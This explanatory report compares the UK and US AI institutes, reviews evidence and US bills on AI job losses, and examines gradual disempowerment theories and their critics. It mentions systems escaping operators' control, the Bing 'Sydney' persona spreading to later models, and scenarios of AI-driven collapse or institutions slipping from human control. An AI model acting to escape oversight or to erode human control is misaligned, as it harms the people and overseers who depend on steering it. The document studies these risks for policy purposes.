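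The American institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The department told it to develop voluntary standards, act as industry's main contact in government, and test systems for demonstrable national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign AI systems for hidden weaknesses. Its agreements with developers are voluntary.

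| Subject | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
|---|---|---|
| Help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks | Studies it | Studies it |
| A system that escapes its operators' control | Studies it | Not named in the 2025 mandate |
| Loss of jobs | Outside its main remit | Not in the 2025 mandate |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Studies parts of it, such as persuasion and emotional reliance on AI | Not in the 2025 mandate |
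| Power to stop or penalise a company | None | None |

Both institutes mainly measure. They can also keep proposals ready, as the FDA did, though companies would be free to ignore any standards the American one drafted. Both belong to departments that also want their country's AI industry to grow, and the Commerce Department told the American centre to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The British agriculture ministry was in a similar position in 1986. These competing aims are a reason to publish test results in full, though they don't show that either institute has softened a finding.

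### Who is responsible for the slow harms

Other bodies handle employment. Statistical offices count jobs, and the US Labor Department does its own work on AI. They can measure labour displacement, but measuring it doesn't oblige anyone to respond. Specialists in AI risk also often leave it out. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, explicitly excludes labour displacement to concentrate on catastrophic misuse and some kinds of loss of control.

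Official emergency planning has a similar gap. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports that Britain's national security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and treats AI as a chronic influence rather than an acute risk. The researchers tried another method, in which they listed possible crises and identified what a government would need to be able to do in each. In a small pilot, existing institutions seemed better prepared for AI-assisted cyber or biological attacks than for loss of control or a concentration of power. The researchers consider this result tentative because they rated only 13 of 65 government capabilities, each at most twice. They also preferred scenarios with a clear trigger or tangible harm, so the method is poorly suited to harms with neither.

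The EU's AI Office comes closer to covering gradual disempowerment, and unlike the two institutes it can fine companies. Its code of practice for the most advanced models requires developers to assess the risk of loss of control, but defines this as people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model. The code also lists wider dangers for developers to consider, including the concentration of power. These duties apply to each developer and its own models, but gradual disempowerment could result from the separate decisions of many organisations even if every model passed its assessment.

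*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud companies and government agencies would state in advance what they will do if certain events occur. The paper cites nuclear safety and public health, where countries agreed on how to classify accidents or report outbreaks before the next one came. The responses would be ready, but each would need an event or a number to trigger it. For job losses, the number could be the employment rate in exposed occupations. For gradual disempowerment, there is not yet an agreed measure comparable to blood lead levels for lead exposure.

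## AI and jobs: the warnings, the data and the laws

American statisticians count jobs every month, which should let officials see job losses far sooner than their predecessors saw lead in people's blood, but the count doesn't show whether AI caused those losses. Forecasts of AI's effect on employment range from mass unemployment to a net gain in jobs.

### What the warnings predicted

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, told the news site Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. CBS News reports in *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* that nothing on this scale has happened so far. The forecast hasn't failed yet, because its five-year window runs until May 2030.

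Other warnings have been larger or vaguer. In October 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders released a report warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs over ten years, more than half of those that exist (Chueri and Törnberg, *Meeting the Coming Wave*, 2026). Sanders was more cautious in remarks quoted by Semafor, saying that nobody really knows. On 4 December 2026, the Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates told Congress in an open letter that "many jobs will disappear, some permanently". The letter gives no number or date, according to IBTimes UK's *Bill Gates Warns 'Many Jobs Will Disappear, Some Permanently'* (2026). Gates accepts that the effect so far is relatively small, but argues that lawmakers who wait for widespread disruption will have too little time to respond.

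Many economists expect something milder, because a job is made up of many tasks. If AI halves the time a lawyer needs to draft a contract, but lower prices bring in twice as many contracts, the firm needs as many lawyers as before. A forecast like Amodei's therefore holds only if demand grows much more slowly than output per worker or AI takes over nearly the whole job. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) reports that experts think the biggest change may be in the tasks people do at work, rather than mass unemployment.

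Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary who runs a $500 million effort to prepare American workers for AI, told Semafor that AI will create more jobs than it destroys, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, but she worries about the people who lose out. Semafor also cites a study by Ramp in which companies that adopted AI increased their workforce by 10.2 per cent over the next two years, and their entry-level staff by even more. The study is weak evidence that AI creates jobs, because companies that are already growing may be more likely to buy new software.

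### A gap among young workers and low unemployment overall

The best-known evidence of harm comes from the records of ADP, the largest American provider of payroll software. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used these records to follow millions of workers up to June 2026 and compared employment trends by age and by occupations' exposure to AI. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in exposed occupations was 19 per cent below where it would have been if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and the study found no evidence of widespread job losses across the economy.

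The 19 per cent gap compares employment of young people in exposed occupations with employment in other occupations, so it can be larger than the share of jobs lost. If the first fell from 100 to 89 while the second rose from 100 to 110, the gap would be 19 per cent, but only 11 per cent of the young people's jobs would have gone. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report in their August summary, *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), that the gap has widened since they first published in August 2025; it was 16 per cent in an earlier version of the study.

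The national figures for November 2026 are far from Amodei's forecast. Unemployment was 4.0 per cent, down from 4.5 per cent a year earlier. The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* also reports that first-time claims for unemployment benefits had just reached their lowest level in more than 57 years, and that there were 1.09 job openings for every unemployed person.

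Some of this is less reassuring than it sounds. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, and the unemployment rate fell while 178,000 people left the workforce, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). Retirements and the Trump administration's immigration crackdown have shrunk the workforce, so the economy needs few new jobs to keep unemployment low. The rate also leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. Low benefit claims show that employers are dismissing few people, but they are a poor measure of whether employers are hiring beginners, because graduates who have never had a job usually can't claim. The Straits Times describes young Americans as virtually locked out of the labour market.

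Researchers disagree about whether beginners are doing worse because of AI. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites American and Swedish studies that found falling employment or hiring among young people in exposed occupations. It also cites work by Fairlie and Wu and by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that found either no distinct fall in junior hiring after language models spread or no higher unemployment. The hiring result conflicts more directly with the Stanford gap than the unemployment result, which is compatible with it because a graduate who wanted a software job but works in a café counts as employed.

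Results for whole countries are mostly reassuring, but some narrow groups of workers have clearly suffered. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, describes one Danish and one American study that found no discernible link between AI and overall employment. On one online platform, writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2 per cent within four months of ChatGPT's release. Other research found that demand for freelance writing and translation dropped sharply, while demand for machine learning programmers rose by 24 per cent. In Britain, firms highly exposed to AI slowed their hiring, particularly of juniors.

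### Why it is hard to blame AI

The Stanford comparison can show that young people in exposed occupations fell behind, but something other than AI may have held them back. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* that the decline began too early for ChatGPT to have caused it. They combined monthly unemployment insurance claims with employment figures to estimate how likely workers in each occupation were to be claiming benefits from January 2015 to October 2025.

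Workers in occupations more exposed to AI, such as programmers, normally claim benefits much less often than workers in less exposed ones, such as builders. That advantage began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release that November. It disappeared in some quarters between 2023 and 2025, but claims in the exposed occupations did not keep getting worse as the technology spread. About 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles showed a similar pattern for graduates, who are often missing from the benefit records. From the class of 2021 onwards, graduates entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and that gap also opened before ChatGPT's release.

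Frank and colleagues think interest rates explain much of this. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, and employers may have cut hiring for office jobs in response. When the researchers left interest rates out of their analysis, occupations exposed to AI seemed to suffer a large setback after ChatGPT's launch. The setback almost disappeared when they included interest rates and let the effect differ for exposed occupations.

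That is good evidence against using ChatGPT's launch as the start of the harm, but weaker evidence that AI had no effect. Interest rates were high for most of the time ChatGPT was available, so a statistical model can easily attribute the effect of one to the other. Rates later fell from above 5 per cent in 2023 and 2024 to just under 4 per cent by late 2026, but the Stanford gap widened between 2025 and 2026. If high rates were the only cause, the gap should probably have started to close. However, the two studies measure different things, and hiring may recover slowly after rates fall.

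Remote work is another possible cause. People can often do the jobs that language models help with from home, and *Will AI Replace Juniors?* cites research by Lambert and Schindler in which the apparent effect of AI became considerably weaker after they accounted for remote work. Iscenko and Millet (2026) accept that young workers in these fields are struggling but consider the argument that AI is the cause flawed. Fortune (2026) reports that critics objected as soon as the Stanford study appeared, although the study had controlled for other economic shocks.

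There is also no single date when AI arrived, because language models improved gradually. An employer might stop hiring because of what it expects the models to do next year. However, in one experiment described by Frank and colleagues, employers who saw evidence of what AI can do raised their estimates of how much office work it could automate, but did not change their hiring plans to match. Researchers also cannot simply ask companies why they laid people off, because an executive who hired too many people during the pandemic may prefer to blame AI, which critics call "AI washing".

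### How much the cause matters to a legislator

Unemployment benefits help a worker who lost her job to high interest rates as much as one who lost it to AI, so Congress could extend them without waiting for economists to agree on what is causing job losses. But a tax designed to discourage companies from replacing workers with AI is much harder to justify if AI isn't replacing them.

Retraining is the easiest remedy to misdirect. Frank and colleagues found that graduates whose courses covered more of the work language models can do found jobs faster after ChatGPT's release, and earned more in their first job if they entered an occupation highly exposed to AI. These graduates may have differed from others in other ways, but the result is a reason not to steer young people away from computing or business because of headlines about AI.

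As in the 1960s, Congress could start paying benefits fairly quickly if unemployment rose. But it can't go back and give a 23-year-old the first job she missed in 2025, and economists have found that people who graduate into a recession often earn less for years. The uncertainty is therefore a better reason to collect data and pass conditional laws than to wait until the studies agree.

### The American record, bill by bill

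Congress has proposed both kinds of measure. The table grades each measure by what it would do if it took effect. A reporting requirement counts as monitoring here, even when it binds companies, because it doesn't directly help people who lose work.

| Measure | Main provision | Grade if it took effect | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Major companies and federal agencies must report AI-related layoffs | Monitoring, with a binding duty to report | Introduced in the Senate in 2025 and the House in July 2026 |
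| Workforce Transparency Act | Companies may give the Labor Department data on AI and work | Monitoring, with voluntary reporting | Introduced in the Senate |
| Make AI Work for Americans Act (Kelly) | Three taxes on the AI industry pay for a workers' fund | Binding rule | Introduced in September 2026 |
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act (Casar) | A tax on AI use pays for new jobs | Binding rule | Introduced in August 2026 |
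| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act (Wyden) | Longer and broader unemployment benefits | Binding rule | Introduced in October 2026 |

None of the five seems to have become law by early December. Bills not enacted before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

The two data bills differ mainly in whether companies can refuse to take part. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote the mandatory one. Warner wrote the voluntary one with another Republican, Ted Budd. FedScoop's *Senators seek Labor-led database on AI workforce impacts* reports that the voluntary bill would forbid agencies to draw an "adverse inference" about a company that declines to take part, although the Labor Department could go to court over data that a company knowingly misrepresented. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI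 support the voluntary bill. A voluntary database could be useful, but the companies replacing the most workers would have the strongest reason to stay out.

Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) would impose a 5 per cent tax on digital advertising revenue, a tax on AI usage and a 50 per cent tax on excess profits. Its fund could pay for retraining, among other things. The bill's listed supporters include the presidents of the Teamsters and a large teachers' union, a former head of the federal statistics agency that counts jobs, and Raimondo, who expects AI to create jobs on balance but still wants Congress to act now.

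Representative Greg Casar's bill would tax AI companies on the number of tokens, or fragments of text, that their systems process. The tax rate would rise if unemployment did, and the money would pay for a new federal agency that creates jobs. Senator Ron Wyden's bill would let people collect unemployment benefits for 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5 per cent, compared with up to 26 weeks now. It would also set federal minimum standards for benefits and cover more kinds of workers (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). Democrats introduced all three bills while in the minority, in the three months before the midterm elections. A sponsor risks little by introducing a bill in those conditions, and the bill has almost no chance of passing soon.

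The executive branch has focused on information and training. In March 2026 the White House published a non-binding framework that asked Congress to expand federal tracking of AI's effects on jobs and add AI training to existing programmes without new regulation. FedScoop reported that the Labor Department was close to launching an AI workforce hub and was improving its wider data collection. An earlier White House plan promised to put workers first. But in FedScoop's *Federal AI policy needs labor-centric approach, lawmakers tell White House*, J. B. Branch of the campaign group Public Citizen objects that the plan contained nothing about preventing job losses. Federal action on job losses is therefore at the second of the five grades, inquiry or monitoring.

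Some states have gone further. Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut has required employers that carry out a mass layoff to tell the state whether AI or other technology contributed to it. Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026), a law firm's review, also mentions new California laws on the use of AI in termination, layoffs and surveillance, and a governor's order to study AI's effect on the labour market. A New Jersey bill would forbid employers from basing any employment decision solely on an AI system's output. National Law Review's *New Regulation on Employer Use of AI-Based Systems in Workplace?* (2026) reports that a committee passed the bill 5–0 in October.

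These laws would do little about labour displacement. A rule that a person must approve each dismissal protects workers from a faulty or biased program, but a manager can still dismiss a whole department because software now does its work. Connecticut's notice addresses displacement more directly, but it covers only mass layoffs. The Stanford study points to young people whom employers never hired, and a company that simply stops recruiting has no layoffs to report. The notice also relies on the employer's account of its reasons, so AI washing could distort the figures.

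Even a binding rule may take a while to have any effect. Colorado's law on automated decisions takes effect in January 2027, but a federal court has suspended enforcement while it considers a challenge by the AI company xAI.

### What legislators in 33 countries propose

Politicians in the United States, like those elsewhere, talk more about training and growth than about help for people who lose their jobs. Chueri and Törnberg collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched for words related to AI and automation in many languages and found 19,411 speeches. A language model then picked out those about work and classified what each speaker proposed, without being given the speaker's party. The model agreed with a human coder on whether a speech was about AI and work in 97.8 per cent of 538 speeches. Agreement was 85.8 per cent on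 a deliberately difficult set of 190.

AI and work came up in 5,317 speeches. Their share of all speeches roughly tripled, from about one in 500 in 2023 to one in 175 in early 2026, but was still very small. The proposals in them broke down as follows.

| What speakers proposed | Share of all proposals |
|---|---|
| Investment in AI and support for its adoption | 55.2% |
| Regulation or restriction | 21.8% |
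| Training | 20.6% |
| Compensation, such as unemployment benefits, shorter hours or a basic income | 2.3% |

Parties differed more in their views of AI than in how often they mentioned it. Radical-left speakers called AI a threat to work in about nine in ten of the speeches where they gave a clear view. Liberal, conservative and radical-right speakers mostly called it an opportunity. The radical-right result is surprising because earlier research linked exposure to automation with votes for such parties. Governing parties were also more favourable to AI than opposition parties, even after Chueri and Törnberg allowed for ideology and country.

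Singapore's government has made AI adoption central to its economic and workforce strategy, and the parliaments of Singapore and Taiwan devote an unusually large share of their speeches to AI and work. A government that fears falling behind more than displacement may discuss the subject and still adopt policies that speed up the change others warn about. In Britain, a speaker from the governing Labour Party acknowledged in 2025 that AI would displace workers and emphasised skills, help with changing jobs and free AI training.

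The speeches are good evidence that compensation was not yet a serious political subject in most countries by the spring of 2026. They are a less reliable guide to legislation, because a party may vote for benefits it seldom mentions. They also end before the three American bills of August to October 2026, all of which included some help for people who lose work.

### Which explanations fit

Lack of public concern can't fully explain the lack of policy action. In an AP-NORC poll in October 2026, nearly 80 per cent of Americans said it was extremely or very important to protect workers in the age of AI. In a June poll of working-class voters for a campaign group, reported by the progressive news site Common Dreams, 73 per cent worried that AI would lead to job losses and 85 per cent supported large retraining programmes. Fewer people seem to feel personally threatened. Gallup found in February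 that nearly one in five employees thought AI or other new technology was at least somewhat likely to eliminate their own job within five years. The survey experiments on automation suggest that people may want protection for workers in general without voting on it.

The simplest explanation for the lack of policy action is that AI has done little harm to jobs so far, which fits both the 4 per cent unemployment rate and how rarely compensation comes up in parliaments. That is a good reason not to spend heavily today, but a weaker reason to reject a law that takes effect only if things get worse. The 52 weeks of benefits in Wyden's bill would cost nothing at present, though its minimum standards would cost money immediately.

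A trigger based on total unemployment could also miss the harm the Stanford study describes. Suppose people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations make up 3 per cent of the workforce. If a fifth of them became unemployed, the national rate would rise only from 4.0 to 4.6 per cent, far below the 8.5 per cent that Wyden's bill requires.

Missing data can explain why a careful legislator would hesitate to tax AI, but not why Congress hasn't passed a bill to collect the data. The bipartisan mandatory reporting bill has been available since 2025. But Congress passes only a few percent of bills, so one or two years without a vote shows little about motives. The White House framework and the Labor Department's hub suggest that at least some officials want to learn more. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a proposal by Warner and the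 Republican senator Mike Rounds for an Economy of the Future Commission. The commission would repeat the approach that worked fairly well for the country in the 1960s.

Disagreement over remedies is probably part of the explanation too. Nearly everyone supports training, but Kelly would pay for it with three taxes on the industry, while the White House wants to use existing programmes. It is also unclear whether money would be enough. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Most said they would leave their job for a guaranteed income equal to their salary, but a fifth of workers said they would stay even if offered 120 per cent of it. The offer was hypothetical, and Jacobs works at Google DeepMind, which supported the survey. If the answers are honest, many people who lose their jobs could be worse off even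 with a basic income that replaced their wages.

The evidence on lobbying is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the industry blocked any particular jobs bill. Leading the Future, a campaign fund that supports the AI industry, entered 2026 with 70 million dollars and has spent heavily on candidates from both parties. These figures come from a project of Demand Progress, whose sister organisation backs Casar's bill, but others can check them against candidates' public spending reports. The companies' support for the voluntary data bill is consistent with Olson's theory, since a firm gains from a rule it can decline to follow. To show more, researchers would need to find out whether the same companies lobbied against the mandatory version.

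The pattern also arises partly because the victims are diffuse. Unions represent people who have jobs, and several supported the Kelly and Casar bills. A graduate who gets no reply to her applications has no union, and can't tell whether she was passed over because of AI, interest rates or a stronger candidate. The parliamentary speeches fit this account. The largest topic among proposals to regulate AI was copyright and the protection of creative work and the media, at 36 per cent, ahead of safeguards against displacement, at 27 per cent. Writers, musicians and publishers are identifiable groups with organisations to speak for them, and they can point to the works that AI companies copied. But legislators could also extend existing copyright law, which was familiar to them, so it is unclear from the speeches how much of the difference came from organisation.

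## Gradual loss of human control over institutions

Statisticians can count jobs even when economists disagree about why some have disappeared, but nobody keeps a comparable count of how much influence people have over the economy, culture and the state. In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues warned that people could permanently lose this influence, and perhaps die out as a result, through many small decisions to let AI do what people used to do. A later version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), appeared at a leading machine learning conference as a position paper, which argues a view rather than reporting an experiment.

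### What keeps institutions serving people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that markets, cultures and governments mostly give people what they want, though imperfectly and without any guarantee. They give two reasons why these institutions serve people. First, people steer them deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. Second, institutions need people to function. A factory needs workers, an army needs soldiers who will obey, and a tax office needs taxpayers who mostly comply. They suggest that this need may matter more than deliberate steering, and that we overlook it because we have never seen a large institution without it.

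If AI does the work, institutions need people less, and people are less able to steer them deliberately. Workers can't hurt an employer by striking if it doesn't need them, and a boycott has little effect if the people boycotting have no money to spend. With AI, institutions could also follow bad incentives more effectively than they do now. For example, a company that profits from addictive videos could use AI to test far more versions of each one.

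Wages make up about 60 per cent of American national income and consumer spending about 70 per cent, so firms mostly pay people to make things for other people. If the money stopped going to workers, firms would depend less on people as both workers and customers. In government, rulers have to allow for the possibility that police officers and soldiers will refuse an order to attack a crowd. A government with automated surveillance and weapons would have less reason to worry about refusal.

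Culture is the least obvious case. Ideas that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear with those communities, which limited how harmful an idea could become. Ideas that AI systems pass to one another wouldn't face that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give an early example, though they consider the actual harm small. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed a volatile personality called Sydney. Users published their conversations with it, later models learned from those texts, and a few lines of prompting can now make unrelated models behave the same way.

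People could lose influence while becoming richer, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Crime might fall and public services improve while officials rely on AI to give advice and to draft and carry out laws. An official who watches living standards would miss this loss of influence. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure necessities, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

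### A government that no longer depends on wages

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the state may fail to correct the economy, and voters may fail to correct the state, because power in one system can corrupt another. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money to influence both law and culture. They add that even a well-meant correction can move the problem elsewhere.

| | Before AI | After AI does most of the work |
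|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 15 |
| Profits | 40 | 285 |
| Tax revenue, at 30 per cent of both | 30 | 90 |
| Share of revenue that comes from wages | 60% | 5% |
| Revenue lost if wages fall by a tenth | 6% | 0.5% |

Suppose the government closes universities or jails union leaders, and wages fall by a tenth as a result. The government would lose 6 per cent of its revenue before AI, but only half of one per cent afterwards. It can afford schools more easily than before, but it has lost most of its financial reason to pay for them.

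The government's revenue has risen by 60, so it could replace all 45 of the lost wages and have 15 left over. Nobody would be poorer, but people would get three-quarters of their income from a state that no longer depended on them. A government that wanted to punish a town or a party could threaten to stop the payments.

The historical model for this is the "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue and can therefore be less responsive to its citizens. Political scientists still disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic, because oil states differ from others in many ways. Norway stayed democratic after growing rich on oil, but it was already a democracy when it found oil, and most Norwegians kept working and paying tax.

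Pensioners are a difficult case for the theory. They do little paid work, yet governments in rich democracies treat them well, probably because they vote. But governments may also treat them well because workers expect to retire one day. No democracy has ever existed in which almost nobody works, so it is hard to know how much elections alone would achieve.

### Kasirzadeh's path to a crash

Other researchers expect gradual damage to end suddenly. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, in which one extremely capable system overwhelms humanity, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

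Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have ruined public debate, surveillance has made people afraid to speak, and household devices are easy to hack. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out parts of three continents. Markets crash, riots begin, and governments can't coordinate a response because they no longer trust one another or their own information. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

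The scenario would support the hypothesis better if it showed that a healthier society could survive the same attack. Simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be a disaster in any decade, so it's unclear how much of the collapse comes from the accumulated damage.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing the spread of Covid-19 and the economic disruption it caused. But the pandemic also supports the objection, since the world economy was larger in 2021 than in 2019. She also responds to the claim that nobody could track so many interacting harms, accepting that the complexity is real but treating it as a reason to build better monitoring. She proposes central oversight of the most advanced AI and a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share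 data, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system.

In Kasirzadeh's account, governments would eventually see a crisis, but too late for it to be useful as a warning, whereas in the account of Kulveit and colleagues they might never see one. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* combines the two accounts in a single pathway and concludes that much of the work of managing the risk would have to come after development, in deciding how society uses AI and making sure that people's basic needs are met. Much of the job is therefore beyond the reach of an agency that only tests models.

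### Why officials would find this warning hard to use

Kulveit and colleagues explain why people might fail to stop the process in future. They don't try to explain why governments have done little since 2025, but their argument suggests some reasons, especially when we compare this harm with older ones.

Handing a decision to an AI usually benefits whoever hands it over. Suppose a bank's AI makes 1,000 loan decisions a day and employees check each one for $5, or $5,000 a day. If they catch two errors a day that would each have cost the bank $4,000, the checking saves more than it costs. If the bank then adopts a better model and the employees catch only one such error a day, the checking costs $1,000 a day more than it saves, so the bank stops it. That decision is correct by the bank's own accounts. But the bank also loses the employees who knew how to judge a loan without the AI and could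 have refused an unfair instruction, and most of that loss falls on other people.

Officials lack a measure of human influence, and they also have no agreed threshold for acting. Kulveit and colleagues list the tipping points as a research question, and Kasirzadeh leaves setting thresholds to later work. An official who believes the warning therefore still can't say whether this year's delegation to AI is too much.

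The harm may also weaken the bodies that are supposed to respond to it. Kulveit and colleagues warn that it could undermine the usual ways a society corrects its course. Lead in exhaust fumes did not stop the EPA from measuring or limiting it, but a parliament that uses AI to summarise evidence, draft bills and answer voters may have to use the same systems to judge whether it relies on them too much.

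The remedies are also costly. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting the assets that AI systems may own, and taxing AI revenue to support human participation. They expect such rules to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more a rule costs, the more reason companies have to evade it. A country that adopts the rules alone may also fall behind others. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who accepts their argument, writes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that all the known options seem horrible. If he is right, Wildavsky's "no solution, no problem" may apply better here than it did to leaded petrol.

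### A simulation that assumes the decline

In the workshop paper *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) tries to connect this harm to governments' older habit of responding to visible crises and neglecting prevention. Sahoo imagines a time when AI matches people at most mental work and helps governments allocate money. In this scenario, AI systems amplify whatever attracts attention, so emergencies use up the budget and experts' time. Human deliberation comes to look slow and expensive, so officials hand over more decisions to AI and become less able to question each further handover.

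The model represents this ability as a quantity *C*, the human capacity to contest and change what AI recommends. If *D* is the share of decisions that officials delegate, then

*C* next year = *C* this year × (1 − 0.08 × *D* − 0.09 if the capacity goes unused).

If officials delegate everything and never use their capacity, it shrinks by 17 per cent a year. Starting from 100, it falls to 39 after five years and to 6 after fifteen. It stays at 100 if they delegate nothing and use it constantly. The equation doesn't allow capacity to rise, so it leaves out the possibility that a government trains new experts, hires more or founds an agency, as the United States did with the EPA in 1970.

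The decline is therefore an assumption of the model, not a finding. Sahoo reports that the conclusion holds for other values of the two rates, and that the point of no return comes after 40 to 50 years at the lowest rates and after 8 to 12 at the highest. But every version uses the same equation, so this check shows only that faster decay reaches that point sooner. Sahoo also reports that a full package of reforms would let capacity recover. The printed equation can't produce a recovery, so that result must depend on another assumption.

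The evidence for the two rates is weak. To support the yearly loss from disuse, Sahoo cites, among other works, an article called *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*. The title suggests that the article is evidence against such a loss and has little to do with how institutions lose expertise.

The paper also tests the idea against the American federal budget, but its figures can't be right. It puts 2007 spending on prevention and long-term planning at 150 billion dollars and describes this as about 86 per cent of all federal spending. The government spent more than 2.7 trillion dollars that year, so 150 billion would be about 5 per cent. Sahoo acknowledges other limits, including its use of a single country and uncertain rates. The model also takes the amplification of outrage as given, although real politicians and companies would stir up outrage on purpose.

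A simulation is useful when it shows that a surprising conclusion follows from plausible assumptions, but here the conclusion nearly restates the assumptions. Healy and Malhotra's records of disaster spending are better evidence that governments neglect prevention, though they do not show whether this neglect would lead officials to hand decisions to machines.

### What one might measure

Measurement is the easiest first step, and several researchers have proposed indicators. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) recommends that organisations track how many people belong to their "decisive coalitions", the groups whose agreement is enough to settle a question.

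Counting the tasks that AI takes over can miss a loss of human control. Suppose a permit needs approval from any two members of a three-member panel. If an AI system replaces one official, every approval still requires the consent of at least one person. If a second AI system replaces another, the two systems can approve a permit over the remaining person's objection, even though this step replaced only one official, as the first did.

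| Indicator | Proposed by | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of major company decisions that AI mostly makes | Kulveit and colleagues | A firm may count a decision as human because a manager clicked "approve" |
| AI's share of national income | Kulveit and colleagues | Statisticians would have to separate AI from other software and machines |
| Share of popular books, videos and other content that AI mostly made | Kulveit and colleagues | Publishers may hide it, and people may still choose freely among the results |
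| Complexity of legislation | Kulveit and colleagues | Laws were already long and hard to read before AI |
| How often people challenge AI recommendations | Sahoo | Challenges may fall because the advice improved or because people gave up |
| Number of people in groups that can settle a decision | Moon and Boudreaux | An official may hold a seat and always follow the machine |
| Ability to return to human decision-making | Moon and Boudreaux | A short drill may not show whether people could manage for a year |

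The last indicator seems the most practical. A tax office could switch off its AI for a week each year and record how many cases its staff handled and how many they got wrong. Officials could then spot a worsening trend while there was still time to retrain people, without first having to settle what human influence means. But the drill would measure only whether staff could work without AI, so a department could pass every year and still let AI make all its decisions for the other 51 weeks.

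### Whether people would notice and resist

The philosopher Petr Jedlička makes the most detailed objection to gradual scenarios in *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026). He argues that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh describe only feedback that makes matters worse. In their scenarios, societies slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition, although disruptive technology has often provoked organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. The people whom AI threatens today often have more education than those workers had and may be better able to organise.

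Jedlička also doubts that the whole world would follow one path. The European Union regulates markets and protects workers more than the United States does, and China's government controls both companies and public debate. He expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds, and some to split into camps that defend or oppose it. Fear of advanced AI could also cause an upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", that redirects or halts the technology before it arrives. In that case, a warning about disempowerment could prove false because people acted on it.

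This is a strong objection to treating the gradual scenarios as forecasts, but a weaker reason to stop worrying about them. Jedlička accepts that some paths could end in disempowerment, and that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them. He also notes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and the machines stayed in use.

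His description is also slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that companies gaining from AI would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, and that automated policing could make protest ineffective. They propose stronger democratic processes to counter this, but they say little about who would fight for those reforms.

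The dispute is largely about timing. American screenwriters won limits on the use of AI by striking in 2023, and the strike worked because the studios still needed them. If the argument about dependence is right, resistance is most effective early, while employers and governments still need people. But that's also when the harm is hardest to see. If people wait until the loss is obvious, strikes may no longer put pressure on anyone. Uneven adoption could help, because other countries could see what happens in one that delegates quickly to AI.

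### Whether slow change is safe

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI will spread much as electricity and the internet did. In a presentation of *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and the spread of those products. There is a big gap between a model that can do something and a product that people find useful. A course page at Aalborg University summarises their conclusion that the effects will unfold over decades and that existing institutions are enough to keep people in control.

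O'Reilly, a technology publisher, reports figures that fit this view. About a year after the release of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7 per cent of paying users were using them on a given day. This is good evidence that people can be slow to adopt a better tool. But the figures are for 2025, and change can be fast even when voluntary adoption is slow, because a company can move all its customers to a new model at once.

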